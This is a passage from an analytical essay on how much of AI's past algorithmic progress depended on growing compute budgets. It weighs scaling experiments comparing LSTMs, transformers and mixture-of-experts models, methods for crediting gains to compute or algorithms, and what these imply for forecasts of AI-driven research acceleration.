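To estimate total progress, Gundlach's team multiplied the gains together at each budget and converted budgets to dates, using the 4.1-fold yearly growth of compute among notable models. By 2023, the total is 3,360-fold relative to an LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic total |
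| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | about 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the logarithmic gain. "Everything else" is mostly mixture-of-experts, which the team assumed to be worth a constant factor of 2. The later transformer components are a small part of it because the team reduced their gains to match the joint experiments.

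The 352 is close to the earlier 365 only by coincidence, because the 365 is for a modern transformer with balanced data. In the reconstruction, that transformer without mixture-of-experts is worth about 1,700 times an LSTM, which is between the 365 and the 3,600 that the rounded curves give.

The total is much lower at small scale. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a measured gain of a factor of 7.9 at the higher loss level. The highest values the team took from other papers were 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.68 for better tokenizers, and multiplying all four numbers gives only about 80. A university group with a few graphics cards and a company with a data center therefore got very different benefits from the same published research.

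On a log scale, the 3,360-fold total covers most of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team estimated by regression. The remaining factor of about 6.5 could include better data, better tokenizers and many smaller innovations, none of which are in the total. It could also come from an error in either estimate.

### Progress relative to what?

Suppose a developer adopts the modern transformer once and never improves it, but increases the training budget 4.1-fold every year. According to the rounded curves, the gain over an LSTM grows by 48% a year if that increase applies to the LSTM's budget, and by 73% if it applies to the transformer's. This growth looks like rapid algorithmic progress, although only the budget has changed.

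The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference method, as Gundlach and colleagues illustrate with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on growing compute budgets. Relative to LSTMs, the gain from these models rises by about 63% a year. Relative to dense transformers, which activate the whole network for every token, the gain from the same models stays at a factor of 2. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore needs to be reported with both its reference method and its budget.

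Steven Byrnes uses a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that the halving time of about eight months from Ho's regression is mostly an artifact of the method. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025, the estimate would include an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody had invented anything in those years.

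The regression can find algorithmic progress among transformers that haven't changed, because Ho's preferred formula uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers. Suppose the shared exponent is 0.08, between the fitted values of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Transformers then improve faster with compute than the formula predicts, and because budgets rose over time, the formula attributes the extra improvement to the date. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, this would create about 26% a year of apparent algorithmic progress. A commenter doubts that the regression would make this mistake, because its data include many models from after 2018 with different dates and budgets. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the commenter argues, the regression should find no progress. This objection would hold if the formula had the correct exponent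 for transformers.

The same error would hide progress among LSTMs, which improve more slowly with scale than the formula predicts. The regression also includes the real gain from switching architectures. So Byrnes is right that an advantage that grows with scale can look like a series of inventions, but this doesn't establish that most of the measured trend arose that way.

Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have been worth less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. This includes a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, 1.5 for the components that Gundlach's team tested and a guess of 2 for those it didn't. Another commenter lists 15 untested techniques from recent Chinese models, including Muon, ways of compressing the memory that attention needs, and training a model to predict several tokens at once.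 A member of Gundlach's team replied that their paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and leaves these out on purpose. The objection therefore applies more to Byrnes's estimate, which runs to 2026, than to the figure of 3,360.

### How reliable are the totals?

The first version of the paper by Gundlach's team gave 6,930-fold by 2023, about twice the current total, and the team's 2026 ICML abstract still gives this figure. The whole revision comes from the first step, from the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's allocation, which fell from 725 to 352. Yet the directly estimated gains rose from 6.28 to 7.9 at the higher loss and from 26 to 29 at the lower one. The newer experiments included larger LSTMs, with up to 20.5 million parameters instead of 11.2 million. In the new data the gain is slightly larger but grows more slowly, and over several orders of magnitude the slower growth outweighs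 the larger initial gain.

A small error in an exponent is enough to cause such changes. Suppose the LSTM curve still passes through its fitted value at 10¹⁷ FLOP, but its exponent is slightly different:

| LSTM exponent | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, LSTM's budget fixed | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, transformer's budget fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.062 | 690 | 18,000 |
| 0.067 | 365 | 3,600 |
| 0.072 | 190 | 900 |

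When Gundlach's team varied the exponents slightly, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. With the curves anchored differently, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The regression's estimate of 22,000-fold falls inside both ranges, but almost any other plausible estimate would too, so the agreement between the two studies only weakly supports either one.

The estimated gains also depend on the compute budget chosen. The 1.3 × 10²² FLOP figure for 2023 comes from a trend across notable models, and the largest runs used far more. At 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the training compute of Gopher in 2021, the rounded curves give gains of about 1,000 and 15,000, instead of 365 and 3,600.

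Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds scale dependence plausible, since some architectures have long seemed to scale better than others, but doesn't consider the paper a "slam-dunk argument". Ho's main concern is that the paper extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude, and the way gains depend on scale might itself change with scale. Ho attributes the small size of the experiments to the team's lack of compute. Ho also notes that the experiments leave out data and post-training, and that better data seems to explain more easily why capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute.

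The LSTM curve is less well supported than the transformer curve. The transformer's exponent agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found in a separate study of compute-optimal training. Gundlach's team found very little research on how LSTMs scale, so there is no similar check on the LSTM's exponent of 0.067. The team made the transformers wider and deeper as they grew, but it only widened the LSTMs and kept them at one layer, because a second layer made them worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes it tested. Someone training an LSTM on 10²² FLOP would surely try other designs, though, and a better one would reduce the transformer's advantage.

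Other choices could have made the advantage look too small. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, while modern models process many thousands of tokens at once. An LSTM compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can access each earlier token directly, so longer passages would probably favor the transformer. The analysis also assumes that both architectures eventually approach a loss of 1.9, but the LSTM might level off at a higher loss. In that case, the gain at large budgets could be far larger than the extrapolation suggests, or even infinite.

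The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grew over the small range they covered, and they make it likely that the advantage was much greater at 2023 compute budgets. They don't show whether it was a few hundredfold or many thousandfold at those budgets.

### Does the gain from mixture-of-experts also grow?

The reconstruction treats mixture-of-experts as worth the same factor of 2 at every scale. Newer research suggests that this gain grows too.

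In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the compute-equivalent gain of mixture-of-experts over dense models grows as a power law both as the model activates a smaller fraction of its experts (the subnetworks it chooses among) and as the training budget increases. They predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts.

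To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks with about a seventh of the dense model's compute. This supports the predicted size of the gain at roughly that compute budget. One pair of models can't show that the gain grows with scale, so the evidence for that is the fitted law.

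Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites this result and an earlier paper that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and argues that Gundlach's team understated scale dependence. The two papers agree that the advantage grows with scale but disagree about its size, since the higher estimate is for a budget 100 times smaller.

The disagreement may partly come from how much data each model receives. Under the formulas that Tian and colleagues fitted, the best amount at 10²² FLOP is about 320 billion tokens for a typical mixture-of-experts model and 180 billion for a dense one. Training both models on the amount that suits the dense one will understate the gain from mixture-of-experts. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post announcing the paper by Gundlach's team, makes this argument about the factor of 2. The commenter reads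 another study's equal-compute experiments as showing a gain of 3 when one expert in eight is active and 6 when one in 32 is, provided the model gets three or six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one.

This may also explain why earlier researchers reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that the benefit of experts diminished as models grew. Their datasets had a fixed size, so the larger models weren't trained on the additional text that makes experts worthwhile. The paper also mentions a separate 2022 result in which the benefit fell sharply beyond 256 experts.

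More recent experiments mostly favor sparser models. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that activating a smaller fraction of the network lowers the achievable loss at all five budgets it examines. Its scaling law has an explicit interaction term, so the effect of sparsity depends on model size. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) adds "null experts", which do nothing, so that a model can use less computation on some tokens. This also improves efficiency, with larger gains at higher budgets.

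An innovation's gain can grow over some range of budgets without the curve being permanently steeper. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines when extra experts mainly change the constants of a scaling law rather than its exponents. If only the constants change, the gain eventually stops growing, and extrapolating it as in the LSTM comparison would overstate it.

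Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to about 11,800, and the share of scale-dependent innovations from 88% to about 97%. A factor of 7 is probably too high for 2023, because Gundlach's team points out that better methods for increasing the number of experts came after the period it studied. For later years, the larger factor would also change the finding of zero progress relative to dense transformers, which depended on a constant gain of 2. If the gain rises with compute, the same models do show progress on that comparison.

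## Would the algorithms have been found and used without the extra compute?

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the training budget, and the advantage of mixture-of-experts seems to grow too. We can't infer from these interactions whether larger budgets led researchers to invent or adopt the algorithms. If they did, compute also caused algorithmic progress, and it could have done so even if the algorithms' advantages were the same at every budget.

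Retraining old models can't show whether the developer would have found the algorithm without the extra compute, because the four outcomes in each case are the same however the discovery happened. In case A, compute and the algorithm don't interact on a log scale, but the developer may have discovered the algorithm only because the larger budget paid for the experiments. In case B they do interact, but the developer may have read about the algorithm in a paper long before buying any extra chips.

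### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of compute is the improvement from adding compute while keeping the algorithms that would have been used without it. The indirect effect is the improvement from any algorithms that the extra compute brings about, and the total effect includes both. *Causal mediation analysis*, a guide to the method, draws the same distinction for interventions that work partly by changing something else.

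In case A, the direct effect of the extra compute is 2.00 of the 3.30 orders of magnitude gained, or 60.6%. If the developer would never have found the algorithm without the extra compute, the total effect is the entire gain. If the developer had a one-in-four chance of finding it anyway, the total effect is 2.00 + 0.75 × 1.30 = 2.98 orders of magnitude, or 90% of the gain.

Even when compute's total effect is 100%, the algorithm matters, because dropping it would make the final system 20 times less efficient. Compute's total effect already includes the algorithm's contribution, so reporting the two side by side counts the algorithm twice.

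Avoiding this requires a rule for crediting indirect effects. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, compare such rules using a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature, which depends on the season. A rule can credit the season's indirect effect entirely to the temperature, entirely to the season, or equally to both. In case A, if the discovery required the extra compute, these rules give compute 60.6%, 100% and 80.3% of the credit, respectively. Heskes and colleagues think the right choice may depend on the context.

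They also criticize Frye and colleagues' practice of counting causes before their effects, because doing so changes the shares even when the supposed cause has no influence. In case B, it would lower compute's share even if compute had nothing to do with the discovery.

*Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* describes how epidemiologists can divide a total effect into four parts when interaction and causation are both present. For case B, the parts below are percentages of the total logarithmic gain, and they depend on whether the developer would have found the algorithm without the extra compute.

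| Part of compute's total effect | Would have found it anyway | Even chance | Would not have found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute with the old algorithm | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Interaction with an algorithm that was coming anyway | 30.3% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Interaction with an algorithm that compute brought about | 0% | 15.1% | 30.3% |
| That algorithm's gain on the small budget | 0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
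| Total effect of compute | 90.9% | 95.4% | 100% |

Compute's total effect hardly changes, because the algorithm helps little on the small budget anyway. In case A, the same range of assumptions moves it from 60.6% to 100%. So the cause of a discovery matters most for compute's total effect when the algorithm would have been useful without the extra compute.

Better algorithms can also lead to more compute, for example by attracting investors who pay for more chips. Economists have met the same problem in growth accounting. Hulten describes how the field came to treat capital and productivity as interacting with each other and responding to the rest of the economy. When two causes promote each other, their total effects can add up to far more than 100% of the progress.

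### How compute leads to better algorithms

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in the original papers. Some examples:

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments, in FLOP |
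| --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. For the others, the number rose about 2.5-fold a year. If each project had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

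This count gives every innovation equal weight, although their value varied enormously. It also leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the figures are a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The figures could still be higher than what researchers needed, since people who are short of compute use it more carefully.

In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer accounts for most of the gain. Its inventors ran their published experiments on a single machine with eight graphics chips. The huge growth in budgets since 2017 made the transformer far more valuable but didn't cause its discovery. Chinchilla's rule is a better example of compute leading to an algorithm. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the rule wasn't found until 2022 because the mistake it corrected mattered little until training runs became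 very large, and because finding the mistake required many expensive runs.

Larger budgets can also make a good idea easier to recognize. Forethought describes pools of algorithms that become accessible as compute grows. In a small experiment, a new method has to beat an old one that researchers have spent years tuning. If poor settings halve the new method's efficiency, a true 1.5-fold gain looks like a loss, but a 20-fold gain at a larger scale still looks like a tenfold gain. Forethought argues that extra compute therefore reduces the need for "research taste", the judgment to pick promising ideas, and that nobody could have overlooked the transformer for long while budgets kept growing.

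Testing at large scale also reveals that some ideas don't work. Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho adds that training models as small as GPT-2 to reason or to respond to human feedback would probably have been a waste of time.

People disagree about how much large-scale testing researchers need. Tom Davidson argues that they can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments are close to the size of the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many of the benefits of scale. Barnett's finding that experiments have grown fits this reply, but it doesn't show that researchers need the larger experiments,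 since they might use more compute simply because they have it.

### How algorithms make compute usable

Training one model on thousands of chips requires a way to divide the work among them, and the transformer's parallel design makes this easier. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix calculations between chips, and pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. FlashAttention makes better use of each chip's memory, and better normalization makes a long training run less likely to break down.

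Much of this work shows little or no gain per FLOP. Of Barnett's 36 innovations, 16 make each training step more efficient or spread training over more hardware, and 13 leave the calculation mathematically unchanged. Those 13 have a compute-equivalent gain of 1, because the same number of operations produces the same model. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure omits such advances. They add that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules, which had small gains in their ablations, also make training more stable and reliable.

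Byrnes argues that estimates of progress are more likely to count this work twice than to undercount it. Suppose a company's training runs use 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure falls to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring it back to 60%.

If the company doubled its chips, its computation per hour would rise from 0.6 units to 0.8 with the old software and to 1.2 with the engineers' new software. Training compute would double, including the factor of 1.5 from the new software. Counting that factor again as algorithmic progress would give a threefold gain in effective compute, when the real gain would be twofold.

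The usual accounting therefore includes this work in total progress but credits it to compute. This misleads anyone who wants to know how much progress came from research rather than from buying chips. In this example, the new software gets 58% of the logarithmic gain if it is added last and nothing if it is added first, because the smaller cluster already ran at 60% and the problem the engineers solved didn't exist until the company bought more chips.

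Byrnes also points out that such improvements have a ceiling, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its peak speed. He guesses that they might speed up a crude early setup 20-fold but can't keep multiplying efficiency year after year. Large training runs can still depend heavily on them. If old software would run a modern cluster at 1% of its peak and new software runs it at 40%, going back to the old software would make training 40 times slower. Ablations that count operations on small models can't detect this dependence. Measuring it requires running old software on a large modern cluster.

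### Two formulas for capability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two formulas for an index of AI capability. In the conventional formula, capability is A·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms help equally at every scale. In the other, an extreme case of scale dependence, capability is min(A, T)·T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two, so better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to take advantage of them.

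| | A | T | A·T | min(A, T)·T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Better algorithms, same compute | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| More compute as well | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If compute (T) is fixed at 100 and algorithms (A) become 100 times better, capability rises 100-fold under the conventional formula, A·T, but doesn't rise at all under min(A, T)·T, which can't exceed T². If compute then grows tenfold, capability grows tenfold under A·T but 100-fold under min(A, T)·T, because the extra compute also allows some of the earlier algorithmic improvement to take effect.

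If A and T had always been equal, both formulas would give T² for every year, so they would fit the historical record equally well. Suppose both rose from 1 to 100. Under A·T, compute gets half of the logarithmic gain whichever increase is counted first. Under min(A, T)·T, compute gets half if its increase is counted first and all of it if counted last. The formulas also give different predictions for what would happen if compute stopped growing.

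Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's team has shown conclusively that A·T is wrong. The experiments are good evidence against it, but they seem too small to be conclusive. The extreme formula also has a problem, because if research kept producing algorithms regardless of the compute available to run them, we might expect a stock of excellent designs that nobody yet had enough compute to use, perhaps even a known recipe for superintelligence.

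Cunningham and colleagues argue that researchers have little reason to look for algorithms they don't have the compute to run, and couldn't check that they worked. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that researchers work on what current conditions make useful. On this view, researchers have found algorithms suited to large scale because developers expected to keep scaling up. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers would look for ways to get more out of the same budget, as academic labs already do to some extent.

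These views make different predictions about a world in which compute stops growing:

- If research effort alone produces new algorithms and they work equally well at any scale, capability keeps rising at the rate of algorithmic progress.
- If discoveries depend on experimental compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, algorithmic progress fades. Their assumption rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone before any data come in.
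- If algorithms need more training compute to be useful, researchers may go on finding them, but the gains dry up.
- If research can change direction, progress may slow at first and then recover.

### Does past dependence on scale make fast progress at fixed compute less likely?

The argument for slower progress is that much of the past gain in efficiency required growing compute budgets. Using an earlier version of the estimates by Gundlach's team, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second. Even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, which can't happen again. But these estimates leave out most progress in data and post-training, so they may understate what is possible at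 fixed compute.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that existing models of a software-driven intelligence explosion leave out training compute as a source of algorithmic progress. They therefore attribute to research effort some gains that came partly from scaling up compute, and probably overestimate what more research effort alone would achieve.

Experiments could be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. For every final run, that is enough compute for about 900 experiments, each 1% of the final run's size. Hiring a million AI researchers wouldn't raise that number. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that, on limited data, a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest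 training runs. It is unclear whether they have to.

There are also good reasons to doubt that progress would slow much. Forethought notes that if different compute budgets give access to different algorithms, the past becomes a worse guide to the future. Freezing compute at 10³² FLOP might leave researchers with far more to discover than freezing it at 10²⁷. Ho and colleagues similarly note that if algorithmic progress depends on scale, better algorithms can raise capability scores much more at a large fixed budget than at a small one.

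Progress from better data may also depend less on training compute. Ho suggests that better reinforcement learning environments might be enough to drive rapid improvement, though the gains from data could depend on scale too.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much developers can achieve when chips are scarce. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, compared with 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100 for Llama 3.1 405B. But Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale. The example therefore supports the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, but it offers little evidence about finding algorithms that need no extra scale.

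Ho thinks innovations that bring huge gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them already. This argument is weaker if research follows incentives, since developers with rapidly growing budgets had less reason to look for them. Past dependence on scale is a fairly good reason to expect slower progress soon after compute is frozen, but much weaker evidence about a long freeze, which would give researchers time to change direction.

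### What can a forecaster use?

Estimates of past algorithmic progress do enter forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI systems could accelerate their own improvement without any growth in compute or human labor. In their rough calculation, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort
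- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index
- the number of index points gained when the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by 1, about 6.5

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return to research is 1. One more index point then has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. They estimate that a point recently raised it by about 9%. This estimate is based on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers, and that reported gain is probably too high.

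This threshold depends heavily on how much past progress research effort would have produced without growing training compute:

| Yearly algorithmic progress due to research effort | Return to research | Increase needed per index point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Tenfold, Ho's guess for all software progress | 2.1 | 7% |
| 1.7-fold, if half of a threefold gain (on a log scale) needed growing compute | 0.5 | 31% |

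At Ho's faster rate, with everything else unchanged, 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. If half of the threefold progress required growing compute, 9% would be less than a third of what is needed. The 6.5 is also uncertain, because it assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable.

Compute's share of past progress, whether 19% or 90%, can't replace any of these numbers. A forecaster needs to know how fast research would improve algorithms on a fixed budget, but training budgets grew throughout the period the historical studies cover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI companies could measure part of this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.
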